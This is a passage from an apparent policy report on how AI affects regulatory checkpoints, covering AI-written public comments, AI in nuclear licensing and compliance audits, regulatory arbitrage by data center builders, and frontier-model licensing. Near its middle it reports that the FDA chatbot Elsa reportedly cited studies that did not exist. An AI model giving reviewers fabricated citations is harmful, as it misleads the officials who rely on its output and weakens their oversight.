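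California has tried to protect public comment with SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law excludes AI systems from the definition of "person" in the state's laws on public meetings, public records, rulemaking and environmental review. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person," according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

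The bill's supporters worry most about small governments. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 or more comments two days before a vote (CalMatters).

The law may do little about the case that inspired it. If CiviClick did not use AI, the ban on AI impersonation would not apply, even if every email was forged. A ban on impersonation by any method would have covered forged emails either way. The law also lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee's analysis describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would not show whether AI wrote an ordinary text comment.

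Checking commenters' identities addresses the problem more directly, and it can ask fairly little of them. An agency could email each commenter a link to confirm the message, or ask for a ZIP code, as an engagement specialist suggests in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. But a ZIP code is easy to fake, and a confirmation link can't catch a campaign that controls the email addresses. The South Coast agency is considering a system to verify that a human sent each comment.

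Stronger checks on commenters would keep out some of the people whom public comment is meant to include. Californians can currently speak at local meetings under an alias, and someone complaining about an employer or landlord may have good reason to. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told legislators that officials could not reliably identify which comments came from humans without invading people's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition fears that an agency could declare an inconvenient critic to be an AI and ignore the comment.

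Requiring campaigns to disclose their funding has fewer of these drawbacks, because the requirement applies to the organizer and not to each person who signs a letter. Knowing who funded the campaign would also have been more useful to the South Coast board than knowing whether software wrote the letters. Federal lobbying law doesn't generally require organizations to disclose what they spend on urging the public to write to officials. A rule that made anyone paid to generate mass comments name the client would close part of that gap, whether or not the campaign used AI. The rule would burden small advocacy groups unless it had a spending threshold, and a company could still hide its role by working through a coalition with an innocuous name.

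## What happens when applicants and regulators both automate the paperwork?

A rule in force can lose much of its effect as a checkpoint if complying with it takes little work. Automated compliance is the use of AI to prepare, check or review the documents that a rule requires. Applicants can use AI to draft applications, assemble evidence and answer a regulator's questions, while regulators can use it to search old files, look for missing material and draft findings.

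The best-documented American case is nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, and it is trying to cut the time it takes to decide on new reactors to 18 months. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) gives rising electricity demand from data centers as one reason.

### A reactor document in a day

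In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which Everstar's AI tool Gordian turned a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, work that usually takes a team of people four to six weeks.

The one day in that comparison covers only the drafting. Specialists had already written the safety analyses that Gordian drew on, experts wrote instructions for each step, and another expert then checked the result.

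The test looked for errors but didn't produce an error rate. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert found the document "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document," meaning a first draft. Gordian usefully flagged gaps in its source material, but it had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. A reactor might normally run between 500 and 700 degrees and have a safety limit of 900. A document that confuses the two could be dangerous even if it is fluent and complete. When the Department of Energy announced the result, it was still developing a scoring system for Gordian's work.

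### What NRC reviewers use AI for

The NRC launched a chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. In March 2026 most of the agency's AI projects were still pilots. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that moving too fast "would actually set us back."

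*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes what SimplifAI does when the owner of an existing reactor asks to raise its output. The review of such a request covers about 120 technical areas. SimplifAI checks whether the application contains the required elements, compares it with earlier ones, and looks up questions reviewers asked in the past. Staff are also testing templates for the written evaluation.

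One of the SimplifAI prompts is for sorting each section of an application into one of three categories, following NRC guidance on how much review a section needs. This use deserves more care than the others. A reviewer can spot a bad summary by reading it next to the original, but if the tool assigns a risky section to light review, no one may read that section closely enough to notice the error. The NRC says that AI does not replace professional judgment, and a reviewer can overrule the sorting. Fully reviewing a random sample of the light-review sections and publishing the findings would help.

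### How many months did AI save?

In June 2026 Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's reviews, and Graham (2026) put the reduction at months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The agency's published figures show reviews finishing early, but they can't show that AI was the cause.

NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* compares planned and actual times for six completed reviews, all of which finished one to nine months early. The review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming saved the most time, taking 18 months instead of the planned 27. At least four of the six reviews ended before SimplifAI existed, and the TerraPower review was in its last few months when the tool arrived.

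Other changes explain much of the speed. The NRC reused environmental information from one Kairos reactor when it reviewed the next, and the second review used 43% fewer resources than planned. The agency also told its safety advisory committee to concentrate on novel issues. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and better management with saving up to eight months, and lists AI as a further opportunity. The White House has ordered an 18-month limit on reactor reviews, and the NRC has proposed narrowing its environmental reviews. With so much changing at once, measuring AI's share would require comparing similar files that reviewers handled with and without it.

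The NRC's comparison covers months and resources but not errors. It could also count errors, such as safety findings that the agency later had to correct. FedScoop reports that senators raised a related worry at a budget hearing in May 2026, when they questioned the risks of fast-tracking while the agency was losing staff and gaining work.

The FDA's evidence is more anecdotal. In May 2025 the agency announced the end of an AI pilot and quoted an official who said AI did in minutes some review tasks that used to take three days. The next month it launched a chatbot called Elsa for all its staff. In July CNN reported that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist, according to FDA employees. If a reviewer has to check every citation by hand, AI saves less time. Neither account is a measurement, and both could be true of the same tool.

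Researchers studying AI in federal environmental permitting have measured its accuracy more than the time it saves. In 2024, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which builds AI tools for these reviews, tested language models on questions about environmental impact statements. The models did better when software first found the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and better on simple factual questions than on open-ended ones. An agency can use these results to decide which tasks to automate, but not to estimate how many months that would save.

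Future claims of faster environmental reviews will need a fair baseline. According to a 2014 government report, the average environmental impact statement took 1,675 days, or about four and a half years. An agency that met the two-year limit Congress has since set would cut that time by more than half without any AI.

Rooftop solar permits offer a better way to measure the effects of automation. Software now checks many of them against the building code, and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's reviews of one such system counted failed inspections as well as days saved. The automated projects failed no more often than others. But those checks follow fixed rules, and an inspector visits the house afterward. A reactor application involves far more judgment, and a mistake in it may not show up for decades.

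### When the two sides' agents talk to each other

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating each side separately leaves most of the delay in place, because it comes from formal questions and answers between applicants and regulators. The reactor company NuScale had to answer more than 4,000 such questions. Even a simple one can take 60 to 90 days, because managers on both sides must approve the wording.

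They propose a shared system in which the applicant's AI agent and the regulator's exchange routine questions directly and log every message. A human reviewer would still have to approve any formal request. Their projection for one large reactor review is:

| Arrangement | Time | Cost of questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 42 months | $89 million |
| Separate AI tools on each side | 21 months | $54–74 million |
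| Linked AI agents | 15 months | $21–44 million |

The $89 million comes from 4,000 questions, each taking about 89 hours at $250 an hour. The savings depend on how much of that work AI can take over, which Dave and colleagues estimated themselves. In their middle scenario, linked agents replace 95% of the labor on routine questions and 55% on novel ones.

In a mock review of monitoring software for a test facility, the applicant's and regulator's agents settled two rounds of routine technical questions in under two minutes. When another exchange showed that nobody had independently checked the applicant's test reports, the regulator's agent drafted a formal request for a human to approve. This is encouraging, but it was one staged case in which the same team built both agents. The projection covers time and cost, so it can't show whether linked agents would let more flaws through.

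More mistakes might get through review if applicants and regulators rely on similar models. Suppose a drafting tool makes a serious mistake in 5% of files, and a reviewing tool with different weaknesses misses one in ten of those mistakes. Then 0.5% of files would pass review with a serious mistake. If the reviewing tool has the same weaknesses as the drafting tool and misses six in ten, the figure rises to 3%. An applicant could easily be using the same OpenAI model as SimplifAI. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing their tools on files with planted errors, especially errors that popular drafting tools often make.

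### Could cheap compliance make stricter rules affordable?

O'Keefe and Frazier say they usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) they both argue that if AI lowers the cost of reaching a given level of safety, a government can require more safety for the same money, or the same safety for less. AI could test models for dangerous abilities, write transparency reports, report incidents and answer regulators. Marino and Lane go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), arguing that AI companies can realistically meet AI rules only by automating compliance.

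O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that laws include an "automatability trigger," which delays a rule until compliance is cheap. Their example is a ban on exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that cost no more than $10,000 per model and misclassified at most 1% of dangerous models and at most 1% of harmless ones.

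The trigger protects small companies from expensive rules. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, dangerous models could arrive before the cheap test, and then the rule would come too late. The 1% limit would also be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, somebody would have to run it on about 300 such models without a miss, and nobody has that many. A legislature could reduce both problems by adding a fixed date on which the rule takes effect even if the trigger hasn't been met.

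AI also can't remove every cost of a rule. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 41% of the cost of steel in nuclear plants, and only part of that is paperwork. Nor can AI shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a hypothetical law that made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights.

Much of the delay caused by accidental checkpoints comes from preparing and reading documents, which AI speeds up. A government that values the delay itself would have to require it openly.

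*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Computing Research Association, is more cautious about automating existing rules. It divides regulatory friction into four kinds. Informational friction is the work of finding out which rules apply, and procedural friction comes from the sequence of approvals and reports. Organizational friction falls hardest on small firms, which have fewer people to share the fixed costs. Dynamic friction discourages firms from investing or trying something new.

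Chaudhri and colleagues would use AI to turn regulations into structured lists of duties, conditions and exceptions, and would let software apply the rules that are precise enough. The original text would stay legally authoritative. They warn that a "blind application" of these tools could entrench inefficiency. Suppose two agencies demand nearly the same report. If each copy costs $50,000, companies will press to have the two merged, but if AI writes the second copy for $10, nobody will bother. The duplicate would survive indefinitely, and officials would still have to store it and perhaps read it. An agency should therefore ask whether it needs a report before automating it.

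### More applications, and weaker ones

When applications cost less to prepare, companies with weaker cases apply too. Suppose an approval is worth $1 million and an application costs $200,000 to prepare. A company will apply only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the threshold falls to 1%. The magazine *Clarkesworld* had the same problem when it received many AI-written stories that had little chance of being accepted.

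Some of the new applicants will be good ones that couldn't afford a consultant. The effort of applying was a crude filter anyway, and a difficult test screens applicants better, as in Carpenter and colleagues' model. AI makes it much easier to describe a test than to run one on a real reactor or real patients, so regulators can recover some of the information that effort used to provide by asking for fewer pages and more original data.

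Regulators would also have to check the data. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies often give regulators inaccurate or outdated information, and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. AI could help agencies find inconsistencies, but it also makes consistent false records easier to produce.

### What happens to the queue

Even a modest rise in applications can cause long delays. In a simple model of a queue, files arrive at random, an office handles them one at a time, and some take longer than others. The mean time from filing to decision, in years, is

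1 / (files the office can decide in a year − files that arrive in a year).

If the office can decide 100 files a year and 90 arrive, the mean time to a decision is 1/(100 − 90), or 0.1 year (about five weeks). If 98 arrive, it is 1/(100 − 98), or half a year. Eight more files make the mean time five times as long because an office with almost no slack recovers slowly from a busy month. Above 100 arrivals a year, the backlog grows without limit.

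Now add deemed approval. Suppose that a file counts as approved if no reviewer has opened it within three months. The 90-day rule that the Cicero Institute wants for medical AI would work in a similar way. The same model then gives these results:

| Files arriving per year | Files the office can decide | Mean time with no deadline | Files approved unread each year, with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
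| 90 | 100 | 5 weeks | About 1 |
| 98 | 100 | 6 months | About 3 |
| 150 | 100 | Grows without limit | About 50 |
| 150 | 200 | 1 week | Almost none |
| 300 | 200 | Grows without limit | About 100 |

With 150 arrivals and no AI, the office can read only 100 files, so a third of the applicants get approval without anyone reading their files. But nobody waits more than three months for a reviewer to open a file, so an agency that reported only its waiting times would appear to be doing well.

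If AI lets the office decide 200 files a year, it approves almost none of them unread. If AI also makes drafting easier and the number of applications doubles, the unread approvals return. An office therefore has to automate about as fast as its applicants do, which may be difficult if it buys software slowly and has to test it carefully.

Whether faster review is safer depends on how many flaws it catches. Suppose a tenth of the files have a serious flaw, and careful reading catches 80% of the flaws while quick AI-assisted reading catches 60%. Under the three-month rule, careful reviewers get through 100 of 150 files and catch eight of the 15 flawed ones, so seven slip through. Quick reviewers read all 150 and catch nine, so six slip through. In this example, quick reading lets fewer flawed files through as long as it catches more than 53% of the flaws.

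With only 90 files, the result reverses and careful review does better. Careful reviewers miss about two flawed files, while quick ones miss about four. An office with no backlog would therefore make worse decisions if it adopted a fast but less accurate tool. An agency can't tell whether such a tool would help or hurt unless it tracks errors as well as time.

Frances Kelsey dealt with her deadline on thalidomide by showing that the application was incomplete. AI could help an overloaded office do the same by searching for missing items on the day a file arrives. An office could also misuse AI by having it write a trivial deficiency notice whenever a deadline came near. A fair rule might let the office pause the deadline once, provided it gives the applicant a full list of what is missing.

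### Learning what passes

Peterson argues that clear, consistent criteria, though normally a virtue in a regulator, also carry a risk when AI applies them. To defend AI-assisted decisions, an agency has to turn vague laws into stable tests. In Peterson's model, some actions are plainly legal, some plainly illegal, and some contested. Better records and clearer criteria deter the plainly illegal ones. After that, standardizing the criteria further can raise the total risk, because a bad-faith insider can then tell which contested actions will pass.

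The insiders in the model are later governments, but the same reasoning seems to apply to companies. Suppose an unsafe application has a 5% chance of passing an automated check, and each reworded version has the same, independent chance. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is then 64%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but an applicant with AI could try thousands of versions overnight if it had a copy of the regulator's tool.

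An agency should publish its criteria, because honest applicants need to know what the law requires. But it could limit the number of attempts, keep the failed versions for a human to read, and ask some unannounced questions. Peterson emphasizes institutions that limit repeated probing, which would also protect against insiders.

### Delve and the hollow certificate

A certificate means little if nobody did the checks it describes. In 2026, the startup Delve, which sold automated compliance to other companies, faced accusations that such checks had not been done. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes how well a company protects its clients' data. The law generally doesn't require this report, but a company's business clients often do.

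An anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, writing as DeepDelver, made the accusations in *Delve* after a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed clients' audit reports. According to the summary in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform generated auditors' conclusions before the observation period had ended and marked security controls as effective without evidence that anyone had tested them. If this is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on worthless reports.

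Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for their own opinions, and that what the accuser calls pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the accuser's claims specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports that Delve later left the startup accelerator Y Combinator, but its departure is not a finding of fraud.

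Part of the dispute can be checked. A report on how a company's controls worked over six months needs six months of records, and AI can't shorten that wait. If an auditor's conclusion is dated before that period ends, somebody should have to explain why. A template prepared in advance would be harmless only if the results were left blank.

Copying the same conclusions into hundreds of audit reports doesn't require advanced AI. Audits were already vulnerable to this because the audited company usually pays for the report and wants a clean one quickly. Automation makes the arrangement cheaper and lets one vendor's bad practice spread to many clients at once.

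Random checks could catch much of this. If a tenth of a vendor's reports had no real evidence behind them, an inspector who picked 30 at random and asked for the underlying records would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. A customer could ask for the same records before trusting a supplier. But many customers want the report mainly to show their own auditors, so they have little reason to check the evidence for it.

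## How do companies find the easiest regulator?

A company that dislikes a regulator's rule can try to arrange an activity's location, form or legal label so that a weaker rule applies. This is called regulatory arbitrage, and much of it is legal.

The simplest way is to move. While California kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads, companies developed them in Texas, as the law allowed.

A company can also keep doing the same thing under another label. Tesla's Bay Area ride service needs no driverless permit because its software counts as driver assistance. Relabeling is legal if the label fits, so disputes are usually about what a definition covers.

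Rules with thresholds give companies a reason to split or time their projects. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a permit that limits the developer VoltaGrid to 49.97 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. At 50 tons, the site would count as a major source and face tougher pollution controls. Accepting a limit just below a threshold is legal if the company keeps to it. But three advocacy groups allege that developers in Texas are also dividing projects so that they count as smaller than they are. Dividing a project is unlawful if the parts are really one plant. Regulators judge this mainly by whether the parts are close together, under common control and in the same line of business.

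Finally, a company can ask a government to waive a rule, as Doctronic did in Utah, or to override another government's rule, as when federal law displaces state or local law (preemption). Both are legal if the government has the authority, but that authority is often disputed.

When companies move to a lenient jurisdiction that also bears the consequences, they are responding to ordinary competition between jurisdictions. If Texas's rules for driverless trucks are too lenient, most of the resulting crashes will be on Texas roads, and Texans can vote for stricter rules. Other states can learn from the result. A government that gets the investment has much less reason to be careful if the harm falls on its neighbors.

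### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started running a data center in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and brought in gas turbines to power it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) says the company installed 35 turbines without permits. The law center represents the project's opponents, but the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, also counts more than 30 and reports that they ran under a 364-day exemption for temporary equipment. E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* reports that xAI argued it needed no permit unless the turbines stayed more than a year, and that local health officials agreed.

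In July 2025, after the data center had been running for about a year, the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP (a civil rights organization) and a local group appealed, but a board dismissed the appeal 6–1.

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It may have chosen the site because an older power plant already stood there, rather than for its regulator. But in July 2025 the regulator told xAI that the plant's gas turbines would need no permit, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

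Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had 18 turbines at the plant in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, put the number at 59, based on regulators' emails. Mississippi had approved a permit in March 2026 for a plant with 41 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed the permit on behalf of three groups.

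On April 14, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. Their complaint covers 27 turbines, installed between August and December 2025, that can generate at least 495 megawatts. The plaintiffs allege that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That figure is the plant's potential, and nobody has measured its actual emissions for the court (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). The plaintiffs also dispute the "mobile" label, telling the judge that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, so "there is nothing 'mobile' about" the plant (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, 2026).

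The U.S. Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the law. Mississippi's governor supported the request, and xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its chatbot, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Judge Debra Brown denied the department's request on October 19. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

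On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. Mississippi's regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, she wrote, but that view did not bind the court. A friendly regulator's opinion can therefore let a company start early but may not protect it if it is later sued. The case continues, and Brown has not decided what xAI must pay or whether it must stop running the turbines.

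### Where federal regulators stand

The Environmental Protection Agency's current rules are less helpful to xAI than the Justice Department has been. In January 2026 the EPA created a class of "temporary" turbines, which may stay in one place for up to 24 months under easier standards, but it still treats them as stationary sources. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) adds that a company may not replace one temporary turbine with another to get around the permit requirement. In Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, lawyers for the NAACP make the stronger claim that the EPA ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits before they run.

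Under the same January rule, portable turbines would stop counting as stationary if the EPA wrote emission standards for them as mobile equipment. Manufacturers would then have to certify that the turbines met those standards. The EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed in March that the agency was considering such a policy, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026). In September, John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Harder that senior EPA officials had described a hasty proposal "driven squarely by concern for data centers." If the EPA adopts it, another company could successfully use the label that failed in Brown's court.

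Fines alone may not deter companies from running turbines before they have a permit. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. The chips that 495 megawatts can run cost very roughly $10 billion. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one wastes about $2 billion. On those figures, even the maximum fine costs less than waiting a year. An order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent.

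The Southaven plant also shows why competition between states may not be harmless. Mississippi's regulator made the lenient decision, but some of the people breathing the exhaust live in Memphis and can't vote in Mississippi.

### The Gulf and orbit

A company can build abroad to avoid American building permits, zoning boards, state air agencies and federal environmental reviews. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about ten times that of the 27 Southaven turbines. OpenAI plans to use part of it. The developer, G42, has close ties to the Emirati government, so the government that grants the permits also wants the project to succeed.

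Companies that make this move are still subject to American regulators, because the chips need export licenses. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The approved chips are a small fraction of what a 5-gigawatt campus could hold, so Commerce can reconsider as the campus grows. Export licensing is also a more relevant check on AI than a hearing about noise, because export officials ask who will use the computing power, though mainly to keep it from China rather than to find out whether a model is dangerous.

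Cheap energy and plenty of capital would attract data centers to the Gulf even if American permits were instant, so regulatory arbitrage doesn't explain the whole move.

Computing in orbit is more speculative. SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. Google plans to test two prototypes. A satellite running on sunlight needs no zoning approval, cooling water, grid connection or air permit for turbines.

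It needs other permissions instead. The FCC licenses the radio frequencies and reviews the plan for limiting debris, and governments coordinate frequencies internationally. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launches and studies the environmental effects on the ground. In 2025 it allowed SpaceX to launch its largest rocket, Starship, from Texas up to 25 times a year. If each launch carried 100 satellites, a million satellites would take 10,000 launches, or 400 years at that rate. SpaceX has other launch sites and can ask for higher limits, but launch permits could easily become the new bottleneck.

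Under the Outer Space Treaty, each country must authorize and supervise its companies' activities in space. A company could look for a lenient country to register its satellites in, as shipowners do with ships, but it would still need the FCC's permission to serve American customers from orbit. None of these agencies examines the AI models the satellites would run.

### Waivers from above

A regulatory sandbox lets a company avoid a rule without moving or relabeling anything. States with sandbox frameworks include Utah, Texas, Arizona and Delaware, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). Texas allows AI trials of up to 36 months.

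The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for a total of ten. That is a long time for a trial of AI. A waiver granted when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 could have lasted until 2032.

A sandbox is a sensible way to learn if the trial is small, has a fixed end and produces public results. It becomes arbitrage if states compete for companies by waiving more rules and asking for less. Evidence from finance doesn't settle which is more common. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) found that British firms raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox for financial technology. That shows investors like sandboxes, but not that customers were safe. The European Union's AI Act is more cautious. Companies in a sandbox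 avoid fines under the act if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage.

Preemption is more sweeping, because it can remove a rule for every company at once. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and called for a preemption proposal to Congress that would exempt child-safety laws and most state rules on data center infrastructure.

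An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. New York's RAISE Act is still due to take effect on schedule.

There is a good case for one national rule, since an AI model crosses state lines as soon as somebody uses it, and a small company can't easily follow 50 different laws. But if Congress displaces state rules without writing its own, the whole country will have no rule. The administration has also been inconsistent about who should decide. It opposes state authority where states are strict with AI companies, but in Southaven it is defending a company that relied on a lenient state. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* that Mississippi argues the NAACP's suit threatens the state's ability to regulate its own environment.

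### Why one lenient place can be enough

A company that can locate an activity anywhere only has to satisfy the least strict regulator. Suppose that ten counties each have an 80% chance of refusing a data center, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so a developer that needs only one approval has an 89% chance of getting it, even though each county is likely to refuse. If one county is certain to approve, the other nine can affect only where the data center is built.

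A company will move only if the time saved is worth more than the cost of moving. For the owner of the $10 billion in chips, getting a permit six months sooner is worth about $1 billion, which is enough to cover high moving costs.

Governments that want investment may then loosen their rules to compete, which people call a race to the bottom. American towns are also doing the opposite by restricting data centers, as Harpersville, Alabama, did with its moratorium. A town that expects to receive projects its neighbors rejected has reason to copy their bans, and each new ban leaves developers with fewer places to try.

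Some activities can't move to another jurisdiction. A robotaxi company serving San Francisco has to use the city's streets, and a pharmacy in Utah fills prescriptions under Utah's rules. An eviction lawsuit takes place in the court with jurisdiction over the apartment, wherever the chatbot that drafted the papers is running. Training a frontier model is much easier to relocate because it needs power, chips and skilled staff, but no nearby customers.

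A large market's rules can also affect companies outside its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's version of this power the "Brussels effect." A company that moves its factories elsewhere must still follow European rules to sell to Europe's consumers, and if making two versions of a product is expensive, it may follow those rules everywhere. The theory fits AI only partly, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, but a company can easily switch off a feature in one region.

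### Did Europe's delays change the products?

Several American companies have released AI products in the EU months after releasing them at home. If European rules work as oversight, the EU versions should differ from the American ones.

| Product | First release | EU release | Publicly known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Clearer privacy information, more user controls |
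| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Text chat only at first |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | None announced for the EU |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None announced for the EU |

Bard is the clearest case of a company changing its product after a regulator objected. Google postponed the European release after Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information. Google then gave users more information and control, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

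Meta made narrower concessions. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta paused its plans. It went ahead with the training in May 2025, after the regulator had led it to improve its notices and simplify the form for people who objected.

Apple seems mostly to have waited. It blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The law's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac but not on an iPhone. As with Zoox's missing brake pedal, the delay depended on the hardware and had little to do with the AI's risk.

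A company can also decline to offer a product in a particular region. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model, released in September 2024, excluded companies based in the EU and people living there.

These are a few prominent cases, not a systematic sample. Companies rarely publish everything they change, and they stagger releases for other reasons, such as adding languages or a shortage of computing power. An order may work faster than a delay. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a way for Europeans to object to having their data used for training. In the same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their chats out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian order helped prompt this change, though OpenAI may have planned the setting anyway.

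When European regulators asked for something specific, companies often provided it, and at least one improvement may have spread abroad. But these requests concerned privacy and competition, and none of the known changes made a model less able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

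## What deliberate oversight could replace accidental checkpoints?

A government that wants to know whether a model could help carry out a cyberattack has to assign someone to find out. Governments and companies have tried or proposed five main arrangements, and each is weak on at least one of the five conditions for oversight.

| Arrangement | Reach | Timing | Scrutiny | Power to refuse | Difficulty of avoidance |
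|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier models (proposed) | Models above a set threshold | Before training, release or both | Potentially deep, but the tests are immature | Full | High for huge training runs, low for open models |
| Voluntary federal review | Companies that agree to take part | Before release | Expert, but secret and limited to hacking | None in the order itself | Low |
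| State disclosure and audit laws | The largest developers | Mostly at or after release | Companies' own reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | None | Fairly high |
| The EU's AI Act | Listed high-risk uses and the largest models | Before sale for high-risk uses | Often the company's own | Officials can order a withdrawal | Fairly high for anyone selling in Europe |
| Companies' own release gates | All of a company's models | Every stage | Best access, least independence | Full | Low, since the company can waive them |

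### Licensing the models themselves

The best argument for licensing frontier models is that it would make companies produce safety evidence they might otherwise skip. Approval has this effect in Carpenter and colleagues' model of drug trials, and Daniel Carpenter has since considered whether the idea would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that mandatory testing and a veto strengthen each other, because a regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on how the company tests it. Drug companies also have reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have the same incentive.

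Licensing could begin long before a model is released. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the process into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In one version, Microsoft would need a license for a data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The regulator could require protection against theft, tests for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training, and monitoring after release. These requirements would cover the internal models that Kwon and Casper worry about. The early stages also matter more for AI than for drugs because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it.

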